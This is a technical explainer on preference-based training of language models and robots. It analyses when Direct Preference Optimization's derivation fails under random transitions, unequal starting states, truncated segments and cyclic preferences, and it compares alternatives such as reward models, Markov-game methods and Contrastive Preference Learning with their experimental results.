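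These results date from 2024 and from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but masking is still used. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026), which trains language models to act over many turns, applies the same mask of valid tokens at every stage, from scoring to the final loss. However, it trains by reinforcement learning with rewards from the environment rather than from a fixed set of comparisons. It also assigns credit using token-level rewards from a copy of the policy with access to extra information, rather than the policy's log-ratio to a reference.

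Researchers are still working on how to assign credit to parts of an answer. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) starts from a reinforcement-learning method in which all tokens of an answer share one advantage, so a database query with one wrong column may still receive credit for every token, including that column. The paper proposes giving the same model two contexts that differ only in the information behind one reward, then finding the tokens whose predictions change most. The methods in *From Reasoning to Agentic* include dividing an answer into segments such as the steps of a proof, branching it into a tree of alternatives, and distributing the reward using a rule from cooperative game theory. These methods would be less needed if preference training reliably assigned accurate credit on its own.

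Rafailov and colleagues hoped that DPO on complete trajectories would also train multi-turn chatbots and agents that browse the web. Xiong and colleagues make a narrower claim for their loss, which is valid only when the history determines the environment's next response, as it does with a Python interpreter. A conversation does not meet this condition because the history does not determine a person's next message.

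## When the normalising term does not cancel

We can see how chance, such as a person's unpredictable reply, affects DPO by repeating the derivation with random transitions, a discount factor, and trajectories that may start anywhere and stop at any point. The resulting identity has a separate term for each way the cancellation can fail.

### The general identity

When the next state is random, the soft Q-value of an action includes the average soft value of the states that may follow it:

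$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

The log-ratio of the two policies is still the difference between the two soft values, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=Q^*-V^*$. Substituting for $Q^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

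The values no longer telescope, because the last term is an average over possible next states, whereas the next step of the trajectory begins from the one state that actually followed. We can fix this by adding and subtracting $\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$, the discounted value of that actual state. Multiplying each step by $\gamma^t$ and summing over a stretch of $T$ steps then gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_0)-\gamma^T V^*(s_T)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t+1}\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

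The bracketed term in the last sum is the *surprise* of a transition, the amount by which the next state turned out better or worse than the average for that action. It is zero when transitions are deterministic.

DPO's loss contains only the log-ratios, so it is correct when the other three terms are zero or are equal for the two trajectories being compared. Rafailov and colleagues' assumptions about text satisfy this condition. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) calls a direct extension of DPO to sequential problems "not straightforward" and uses a different derivation, based on how often a policy visits each state and action. That derivation also needs deterministic transitions and a shared starting state. A separate reward model avoids the issue because it represents the left-hand side of the identity directly.

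### Different starting states

In the two-step tree from the token-level derivation, two segments can start in different states. If the first takes the better action at "left", it earns 2, while a second that takes either action at "right" earns 1. The true difference is 1, so people should choose the first segment about 73 per cent of the time. The implicit rewards are 0.566 and 0, so the optimal policy's log-ratios predict only 64 per cent. The implicit difference is too small by 0.434, which is $V^*(\text{left})-V^*(\text{right})$.

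This also distorts training. If the data contained only comparisons of the better left action with the two right actions, DPO would push the implicit difference towards 1. But an action with a reference probability of one half can have an implicit reward of at most $\log 2\approx0.693$, reached when the policy always takes that action. Training would therefore keep pushing the probability of the better left action towards 1, although the optimal policy takes it 88 per cent of the time.

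The error disappears if the two starting states have the same soft value. But if one robot clip starts with a nearly clean table and another with a pile of dishes, their starting states have different soft values.

### One rated trajectory

The starting value also remains when there is no second trajectory to subtract. Users of a chatbot often give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that such ratings are cheaper and far more plentiful than comparisons. But the reward of one rated answer is its implicit reward plus $V^*(x)$, so a training method needs to know $V^*(x)$ to determine whether the policy should make the answer more or less likely. In the tree, a path through "right" has a return of 1, which looks like a good rating compared with the worst path's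 0. But the soft value of the start is 1.240, so the path's implicit reward is −0.240, and the optimal policy takes it less often than the reference policy does (0.197 against 0.25).

According to Richemond and colleagues, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), an earlier method for single ratings, assumes that the partition function is the same for every prompt in a batch. Their analysis implies that one constant is enough if all prompts have the same soft value. But an easy factual question, for which nearly every answer gets a thumbs-up, has a higher soft value than a hard programming task. Richemond and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate each prompt's value.

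### Segments that stop early

The term $-\gamma^T V^*(s_T)$ accounts for the value of what could still follow when a segment stops. Suppose each clip in the tree ends after the first move. Neither move earns anything, so people who judge only the reward inside the clip are evenly split. DPO would learn to go left and right equally often, but the optimal policy goes left 61 per cent of the time because the better action lies on that side. A robot trained this way would learn nothing from a clip that ends just before its arm knocks over a glass. The same problem occurs when a time limit interrupts a task, unless the task actually ends there.

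Discounting reduces this error only for long segments. With $\gamma=0.99$, the final value still has 78 per cent of its weight after 25 steps, but less than 1 per cent after 500. The comparison between two segments is also correct if transitions are deterministic and the segments have the same length, start state and end state.

The analysis so far assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward it contains. Someone who sees the arm swinging towards the glass may well rate the clip lower because of what is about to happen, in which case the analysis changes.

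### A gamble that DPO gets wrong

Random transitions are harder to handle because two trajectories can start in the same state, both run to the end, and still have different surprises. The effect of these surprises does not disappear with enough data, even though the surprises of an action average to zero.

Suppose a policy chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 5 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The reward arrives at a second step, where there is no choice to make. Let $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=1$, and let the reference policy pick each action half the time. The gamble's expected reward is 1.25, so the optimal policy takes it with probability $\sigma(1.25-1)=\sigma(0.25)\approx0.562$. The soft value of the starting state is about 1.133.

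| Trajectory | Probability given the action | Return | Implicit reward | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | −0.133 | 0 |
| Gamble, won | 0.25 | 5 | 0.117 | 3.75 |
| Gamble, lost | 0.75 | 0 | 0.117 | −1.25 |

In each row, the soft value of the start, the implicit reward and the surprise add up to the return. The won and lost gambles have the same implicit reward because the log-ratio depends only on the policy's choices, which were the same in both.

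Now suppose that people compare complete trajectories according to the Bradley–Terry model. They prefer a won gamble to the safe payment with probability $\sigma(5-1)\approx0.982$ and a lost gamble with probability $\sigma(0-1)\approx0.269$. Over all comparisons between the two actions, the gamble is the winner this often:

$$0.25\,\sigma(4)+0.75\,\sigma(-1)\approx0.447$$

DPO has only one implicit reward for the gamble, so it can at best match this overall rate. Comparing one gamble with another does not help, because both have the same implicit reward under any policy. With unlimited data, DPO's policy gambles with probability 0.447 and so favours the safe action, which is worse on average. Under the penalised objective, DPO's policy achieves 1.106, which is lower than both the untrained reference policy's 1.125 and the optimal policy's 1.133.

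The error arises because $\sigma$ is curved. The average lead of the gamble over the safe action is $0.25\times4+0.75\times(-1)=0.25$, and applying $\sigma$ to that average gives the correct 0.562. DPO instead fits the average of $\sigma(4)$ and $\sigma(-1)$, with the same weights. Doubling the lead from 2 to 4 raises the chance that people prefer the gamble only from 88 to 98 per cent.

A smaller penalty makes the mistake larger. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gambles 92 per cent of the time and DPO's policy 11 per cent. DPO can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.75 and −3 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. That average is below the safe reward of 1, but people would prefer the risky action's trajectories 55 per cent of the time, so DPO would favour it. This would matter for a robot that usually saves a few seconds by moving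 fast but occasionally breaks something expensive.

Randomness can reverse the order of two actions only if it is asymmetric, as with a rare large gain or loss. When the randomness in a comparison is symmetric, DPO underestimates the difference between the actions but still gives the better one the higher probability. For example, if the gamble instead paid 4.25 or −1.75 with equal probability, its average would still be 1.25, and DPO would choose it with probability 0.511, which is too low but still above one half.

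### Why a reward model avoids the error

A reward model that scores the outcome can give the won and lost gambles different scores. Comparisons with the safe payment imply a gap of 4 for the won gamble and −1 for the lost one. If the safe payment scores 1, the won gamble scores 5 and the lost one 0. Reinforcement learning then runs the policy many times and averages the scores, which gives 1.25 for the gamble. The reward model has already undone the effect of $\sigma$, so this average is over rewards.

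For this to work, the model's input must include the outcome. If the input were only the initial choice, the model would assign the gamble a single score, fit the same 0.447, and make the same error as DPO. The second stage also needs fresh attempts or a model of the environment to determine how often each outcome occurs.

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, average in the correct order without a reward model. They change the policy's parameters slightly, run the old and new policies, and ask a large panel to compare the two trajectories. If 98.2 per cent of the panel prefers one trajectory, inverting $\sigma$ gives a difference in return of 4. Averaging these differences over many pairs estimates how much better the new policy is, and the algorithm uses this estimate to decide which way to move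 the parameters. Each pair needs many judgments, because a panel of ten would usually be unanimous about the won gamble, and a unanimous vote corresponds to an infinite difference. Zhang and Ying limit such extreme values, and their error bound shrinks as the panel grows.

The timing of the judgment matters too. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) consider people who compare two actions in the same state by their soft Q-values. Such a person would compare the gamble's 1.25 with the safe action's 1 before knowing the outcome, and choose the gamble 56.2 per cent of the time. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a logistic loss on the policy's log-probabilities is then minimised only by the optimal policy, even with random transitions, if the data cover all pairs of actions evenly. Their theorem uses a bonus for randomness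 in the policy instead of a reference policy, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference, as in the example. Random transitions are therefore harmful only when people judge how things turned out, but judging by soft Q-values requires people to know the odds and the best way to continue.

### Conversations and other random observations

Xiong and colleagues derive the undiscounted form of the identity for a language model that exchanges messages with an environment. They state that when the observations are random, such as replies from a person or another language model, their multi-turn DPO loss is biased and cannot lead to the optimal policy.

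They also explain why it fails to treat the whole trajectory, including the environment's messages, as a single answer in the original DPO loss. The environment's probabilities are the same under the trained and reference policies, so they drop out of the ratio, which leaves the same loss as before and seems to require no assumption about transitions. But the formula behind DPO assumes that a policy can choose any distribution over answers. Applied to whole trajectories in the gamble, it gives winning a probability of about 0.91, whereas a real policy wins at most 25 per cent of the time because it cannot influence the odds.

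The size of the missing term depends on how much the environment's response changes the future. If $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the next state's soft value at step $t$, Xiong and colleagues show that with probability at least 0.9 the total surprise is no larger than

$$4\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}$$

When each turn contributes a similar variance, this bound grows with the square root of the number of turns, so it is ten times as large for 100 turns as for one. Uncertainty about whether a user will reply "thanks" or "thank you" adds almost no variance, since the conversation has much the same value either way. But uncertainty about whether a user will reveal an important fact could add a lot. In the gamble, the standard deviation of the surprise is about 2.2, while the two actions differ in value by only 0.25.

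Xiong and colleagues suggest handling random observations by training a value network to estimate the missing term and adding the estimate to the loss as a margin. They leave this for future work and note that it would make the distinction between direct methods and ordinary reinforcement learning less clear. Their theoretical guarantee for random and unknown transitions applies to a different procedure, which first estimates the reward and the transition probabilities and then plans with them.

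### A test with unreliable movement

Zhang and Ying tested DPO with random transitions on a grid of 25 squares. About half of the squares held a reward, positive or negative, drawn from a normal distribution. An agent started in the centre and made 20 moves, each with a 0.4 probability of going in the opposite direction to the one chosen. Choosing "up" instead of "down" therefore raised the chance of going up only from 40 to 60 per cent. Between updates, 1,000 simulated judges compared each of 1,000 pairs of trajectories, and their answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. The policy had a separate parameter for every action in every square, so it could represent any rule for moving.

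| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Zhang and Ying's method | 1.94 |
| Reward model followed by PPO | 1.80 |
| Online DPO, with new comparisons during training | 1.71 |
| DPO | −4.13 |

Each average has a margin of 0.09. DPO's score is consistent with the theory, but Zhang and Ying give two possible reasons for it. The loss is valid only for deterministic transitions, and DPO also stays close to its reference policy, which was poor. The second reason probably explains most of the gap, because online DPO uses the same loss in the same environment and comes within 0.09 of the reward model. Zhang and Ying attribute online DPO's remaining shortfall to the loss, but the shortfall is about as large as the margin, which comes from repeated evaluation of the final policies.

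Khorasani and colleagues used the same kind of grid and had simulated judges compare trajectories. Their method, which has a logistic loss like DPO's but no reference policy, came close to PPO trained on the true rewards. The bias from random transitions is certain in theory, but it seems to have been small on this grid. Neither experiment included a rare large gain or loss like the one in the gamble, which would make the error easiest to see.

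### Preferences that no score can explain

The identity expresses a return in terms of a policy, so it is useful only if people's comparisons depend on returns. The cancellation also needs them to depend on the difference between two returns, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Whether such returns exist can be checked from the preferences themselves. Define the log-odds of a preference as

$$f(A,B)=\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)}$$

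Under the Bradley–Terry model, $f(A,B)=R(A)-R(B)$. For any three answers to the same prompt, these differences must cancel around the triangle:

$$f(A,B)+f(B,C)+f(C,A)=0$$

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the converse in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If the log-odds sum to zero around essentially every triangle, then the answers can be given scores that explain all the preferences.

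Cyclic preferences violate this condition, and they can arise even when every individual is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each log-odds is $\log 2\approx0.693$, so the sum around the cycle is about 2.08. If the data contain each pair equally often, DPO's best fit gives all three answers the same implicit reward, which leaves the policy at its reference. If the reference policy gives A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, DPO would leave it unchanged, although people would prefer C to its output 62 per cent of the time.

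A consistent ranking can violate the condition too. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 73 per cent of the time, the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1 instead of 0. Scores that fit the first two preferences would predict 88 per cent for the third. When DPO is fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons, it predicts about 66 per cent for each of the first two and 80 per cent for the third. It still ranks the answers correctly but gets the strength of every preference wrong, and those strengths determine how far the policy moves from its reference.

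A larger network does not solve this problem. Wills and colleagues split DPO's excess loss into a part due to the limits of the network and a part due to the triangles, measured by the average squared sum around them. More capacity can make the first part as small as one likes but leaves the second unchanged. A reward model that gives each answer one score has the same limitation. (Restrictions on which policies a network can represent are a separate source of error.)

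### Replacing scores with a game

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) has two policies compete instead of using scores. Both start from the same prompt and hold separate conversations. After each turn, a judge compares the two conversations so far, and each policy's reward is the probability that its own conversation is preferred, so the two rewards add up to 1. Because the judge sees each conversation from the start, an advantage in an early turn can count again in later comparisons, which fits the paper's aim of giving early steps more credit.

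The goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no opponent can beat on average. Such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic. In the example with three people, always giving answer A loses to always giving C, but giving each answer a third of the time wins half the comparisons against any opponent. The method also allows random transitions in principle, because it values a turn by averaging over what may follow.

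Wu and colleagues' basic algorithm, Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO), approaches the equilibrium through repeated updates. Let $\bar Q^k(s,a)$ be the expected number of remaining comparisons that the policy $\pi^k$ wins against itself if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The update is

$$\pi^{k+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi^k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\bar Q^k(s,a)}}{Z^k(s)}$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a penalty, with the previous policy as the reference, expected wins in place of the reward, and a learning rate $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$. It also contains the partition function $Z$. MPO's loss fits the log-ratio for one answer at a time, so there is no second $\log Z$ to cancel the first. Wu and colleagues replace $\log Z$ with $\eta$ times half the number of remaining turns, so that a policy whose answers all tie would stay unchanged. A policy compared with itself from the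 same state wins half of the remaining comparisons on average, so the substitute equals the average of $\eta\bar Q^k$. The true $\log Z$ is at least as large as this average, and close to it when $\eta$ is small. A second version, OMPO, also uses the previous round's results to predict the next change. In theory, it needs about twice as many updates to halve the remaining error, while MPO needs four times as many.

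In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on conversations with several turns. A small model called PairRM supplied the comparisons, and GPT-4o mini rated the results from 1 to 10. Before this training, the model scored 6.22. Two of the other methods help separate the effect of comparing individual turns from the effect of dropping the Bradley–Terry model. Step-DPO applies DPO to individual turns, and SPPO drops the Bradley–Terry model but compares whole conversations. The table gives each method's best score over three rounds of training.

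| | Compares whole conversations | Compares individual turns |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the Bradley–Terry model | DPO: 6.36 | Step-DPO: 6.55 |
| Does not use it | SPPO: 6.58 | MPO: 6.74 |

Each change is associated with a gain of about 0.2, and OMPO reached 6.78. The losses also differ in other ways, so the gain from dropping the Bradley–Terry model may not come from handling cycles. To save computation, Wu and colleagues also simplified the game described in the theory by estimating the value of an answer from the current turn alone. Including later turns made little difference by the third round. On mathematics problems, with a different model as the judge, OMPO solved an average of 72.8 per cent across two tests. Step-DPO solved 71.8 per cent with the same judge, and a version in which GPT-4 located the first wrong step solved 72.6 per cent.

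Wu and colleagues cite work from 1969 and 1970 to support their claim that people's averaged preferences are often cyclic. Their own comparisons came from models, so the experiments do not show how often cycles occur in human data or how much they harm DPO.

### Conditions for the cancellation

Given enough data and a policy that can take any form, DPO's loss leads to the optimal policy if the following conditions hold.

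| Condition | What remains if it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both trajectories start in the same state, or in states with equal soft value | $V^*(s_0)-V^*(s_0')$ | Implicit difference of 0.566, true difference of 1 |
| Each judgment compares two trajectories | $V^*(s_0)$ | Implicit reward of −0.240 for a path with return 1 |
| Both trajectories run to the end, or stop in states with equal discounted soft value | $-\gamma^TV^*(s_T)+\gamma^{T'}V^*(s'_{T'})$ | DPO goes left 50 per cent of the time, the optimal policy 61 per cent |
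| Transitions are deterministic, or chance does not affect the soft value of the next state | The difference between the two sums of surprises | DPO gambles with probability 0.447, the optimal policy 0.562 |
| Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so log-odds sum to zero around every triangle | No scores exist that explain the preferences | A three-way cycle leaves DPO at its reference policy |

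## The view that people judge by regret, so nothing needs to cancel

The leftover values and surprises in the last section come from assuming that people score a segment by the reward it contains. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that people prefer the segment with less *regret*, the one whose actions come closer to the best course available. A person's score for a segment is then just the sum of log-ratios, with no other terms that need to cancel.

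### Two models of a judgment

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people judge by regret. The paper calls the usual assumption the *partial-return model*, because it adds up the rewards inside a segment and ignores everything before and after. In one of its examples, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the impact, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape is penalised within its clip, so the partial-return model favours the car that is about to crash. Hejna and colleagues give a similar case, in which a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. A clip of the robot moving towards the goal scores the same as one of it moving away, as long as neither clip reaches the goal.

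The *regret model* keeps the logistic form of the Bradley–Terry model but gives each segment a different score:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)=-\sum_t\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)$$

$$P(\tau^+\succ\tau^-)=\sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\tau^-)-\mathrm{regret}(\tau^+)\big)$$

Here $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$ are the two segments, and $A^*=Q^*-V^*$ is the optimal advantage. Since $Q^*$ averages over everything that may follow an action, buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. When transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the intermediate values cancel and the regret of a segment with $T$ steps becomes

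$$V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

A segment therefore gets credit for the state it ends in, and it has to achieve more if it starts in a good one. Someone who marks down a clip because the robot's arm is swinging towards a glass is judging this way.

The two models make the same predictions when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and have deterministic transitions. Comparisons of complete answers to one prompt meet all three conditions, so they cannot show which model is right.

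### A loss without a partition function

Since $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=A^*$ at every state, even with random transitions, Hejna and colleagues can substitute the policy for the advantage in the regret model. They mostly work without a reference policy and instead give the policy a bonus for randomness, with strength $\alpha$, so that $A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. The result is the loss of Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL):

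$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

No $Z(s)$ appears because the advantage is $Q^*$ minus the soft value $\beta\log Z(s)$. The subtraction happens at each state, so the two segments may start in different states and stop before the episode ends. They still need equal lengths, since each extra step adds another log-probability to the sum.

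The earlier two-step and gamble examples show the difference. The percentage in each row below is how often people prefer the option named first.

| Comparison | People judge by partial return | People judge by regret | Prediction from the optimal policy's log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better action at "left", or either action at "right" | 73 | 64 | 64 |
| First move left, or first move right, with the clip ending there | 50 | 61 | 61 |
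| Gamble, or safe action, over all outcomes | 45 | 56 | 56 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the errors in the previous section came from its assumption about how people judge. The same log-ratios are correct for people who judge by regret.

DPO is the special case in which every segment has one step and both segments start in the same state. The advantage is then $r(s,a)-V^*(s)$, and the two copies of $V^*(s)$ cancel. If people judge regret under a penalty for leaving a reference policy, each $\alpha\log\pi_\theta$ becomes $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the loss uses a sum of DPO's log-ratios over many steps. Rafailov and colleagues derived the same sum for text a year later from the partial-return model, assuming deterministic transitions and a shared start. Either derivation can therefore justify the same training code, but only the regret derivation allows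 comparisons between segments that start in different states.

CPL keeps the logistic form, so cyclic preferences are as much of a problem for it as for DPO. It also requires knowing the rater's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues admit would be hard to communicate to the rater.

### What the comparisons determine

Training the policy directly avoids a problem with training a network to predict advantages and deriving a policy from it afterwards. True advantages satisfy $\sum_a e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}=1$ at every state, and enforcing this on a large network is impractical, especially when the actions are continuous. A policy meets this constraint automatically because its probabilities add up to one.

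Hejna and colleagues call an advantage function *consistent* if it is the optimal advantage for some reward, and they prove that CPL always learns a consistent one. The proof uses $\alpha\log\pi_\theta$ itself as the reward. Any other policy $\pi$ then receives, at each state it visits,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

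which is never positive and reaches zero only at $\pi=\pi_\theta$. This is a weak guarantee, since any policy is optimal for some reward by the same argument, and that reward need not be the one people care about.

Hejna and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, that CPL finds the optimal policy for the person's own reward. It assumes unlimited comparisons of all possible segments, judgments that follow the regret model, and a policy that can take any form. Perfectly fitted preferences determine the advantage sum of every segment up to one shared constant. To isolate single steps, the proof exponentiates these sums and adds them up over all choices of the last action. The exponentiated advantages for that action sum to one, whether true or learned, so the last step drops out. Repeating this leaves a single step, and requiring probabilities to sum to one also fixes the constant.

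A reward model has no such requirement. If both segments have the same length, adding the same amount to the reward for every step does not change the partial-return model's predictions. But it can change the best policy when a task may end early. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

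Real datasets leave much more of the policy undetermined. Suppose a state offers three actions, and people have compared only the first two, preferring each half the time. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these data perfectly. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 fits them equally well, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two. This second policy usually takes an action that nobody has judged. In general, each comparison constrains one weighted sum of log-probabilities, and there are usually far more state–action pairs than comparisons.

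Hejna and colleagues deal with unseen actions by multiplying the losing segment's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, adapting an idea from earlier work. Raising the log-probabilities of both segments equally then lowers the loss, so training favors policies that put more probability on actions in the data. Without $\lambda$, both policies in the example have a loss of 0.69 per comparison. With $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the first has a loss of 0.88 and the second 1.43.

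The convergence theorem covers only the loss without $\lambda$, and the correction can shift the learned policy away from the optimal one. With two actions whose advantages differ by 1, the optimal policy takes the better one 73 per cent of the time. At $\lambda=0.5$ and with unlimited data, the policy that minimizes the corrected loss takes it 75 per cent of the time. An error of this size seems acceptable when the alternative is a robot that mostly does things absent from its training data.

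### Tests with computed regret

The main experiments used MetaWorld, a benchmark of tasks for a simulated robot arm. For each of six tasks, Hejna and colleagues trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 attempts, and cut out segments of 64 steps. They trained a second policy with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, until it succeeded every time. They used this second policy's Q-values to estimate each segment's regret and, in each comparison, labeled the segment with less regret as preferred.

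The "dense" datasets contained comparisons of every pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million in total. The "sparse" datasets contained 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons. Some policies received the simulator's exact state, and others received only 64 × 64 pixel images. CPL first trained each policy to imitate all the segments, then trained it on the comparisons.

The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward model and then optimises a policy against it with Implicit Q-Learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for fixed datasets. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, first for P-IQL and then for CPL.

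| Task | State, dense | State, sparse | Images, dense | Images, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 70.6 / 80.0 | 75.0 / 83.2 | 83.7 / 80.0 | 80.0 / 78.5 |
| Button Press | 16.2 / 24.5 | 19.5 / 29.8 | 22.1 / 27.5 | 27.2 / 31.3 |
| Door Open | 69.0 / 80.0 | 79.0 / 77.9 | 68.0 / 73.6 | 74.8 / 70.2 |
| Drawer Open | 71.1 / 83.6 | 76.2 / 79.1 | 76.0 / 80.3 | 80.3 / 79.5 |
| Plate Slide | 49.6 / 61.1 | 55.5 / 56.4 | 51.2 / 57.3 | 54.8 / 61.0 |
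| Sweep Into | 60.6 / 70.4 | 73.4 / 81.2 | 67.7 / 68.3 | 72.5 / 72.0 |
| Average | 56.2 / 66.6 | 63.1 / 67.9 | 61.5 / 64.5 | 64.9 / 65.4 |

CPL's advantage is about 10 points with exact states and dense comparisons but almost disappears with images and sparse comparisons. Each figure comes from three or four training runs and describes the best stretch of training, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Tuning may also explain part of the advantage with dense data. The researchers chose every method's settings with 10,000 comparisons and kept them for larger sets, on which P-IQL's reward model sometimes failed to fit the data.

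CPL also did better than copying the best 5 or 10 per cent of the recorded attempts, so it learned more from the comparisons than which attempts to imitate. PPO could try out actions in the simulator during training and used up to 25 times as much data, but it did not consistently beat CPL.

The saving in computation is clearer. P-IQL trains a reward model, two value functions and a policy, whereas CPL trains only the policy. In a test of 200,000 training steps on images with one graphics card, CPL had 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours, while P-IQL had 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours.

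The labels in these tests were calculated from regret, so they fit CPL's assumption that people judge by regret. The tests show how well the loss works if that assumption is true, but they cannot show whether it is. CPL's lead over P-IQL isn't evidence for the regret model either. P-IQL assumes that people judge by partial returns, so with these labels its reward model learns the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that this substitution leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and they expected it to help P-IQL, because an agent rewarded with advantages needs to look only one step ahead.

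### Tests with human labels

Hejna and colleagues also used human comparisons from an earlier study of two simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Each dataset that included expert behaviour ("Medium-Expert") had 100 comparisons, and each dataset from a policy's earlier training ("Medium-Replay") had 500. These were too few for CPL alone, so the researchers first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. This brought back a separate training stage before the policy was trained, although the model did not score individual actions.

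The competitors were P-IQL and Preference Transformer, which uses a more elaborate reward model with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Medium-Expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker-Medium-Replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

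CPL won clearly on one dataset and lost badly on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences for Walker-Medium-Replay do not follow the regret model, because one person made them all using rules planned in advance. They learned how the preferences were made from the people who ran the earlier study, but they did not test whether this explains the result. If it does, CPL can fail when a rater follows a simple checklist, and many organisations would instruct their raters to use one.

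### Whether people judge by regret

Knox and colleagues tested the premise with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins added 1 and roadblocks took 1 away. Participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, read the rules and drove the van in practice rounds. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, and could also call the clips the same or say they could not tell. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 50 participants and 1,812 preferences.

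The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate each model's predictions and compare them with people's choices. They measured the error as the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

| Model | Average error on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Every choice is a coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return, although neither model came close to predicting every answer. The regret model's error of 0.57 means that it typically gave the chosen answer a probability of 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for partial return. Answers of "the same" keep both errors high, since no model can have an error below 0.69 on them. Knox and colleagues also made the best route hard to find from most squares, which should make the regret model less accurate because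 it assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour.

Another analysis grouped pairs of clips by their difference in partial return, to isolate what the partial-return model leaves out. Within these groups, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation had improved more between start and end. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups large enough to test.

The choice of model also affected what a system could learn from the answers. When Knox and colleagues divided the data into small sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, a reward learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than one learned under the partial-return model. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always did well. They had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

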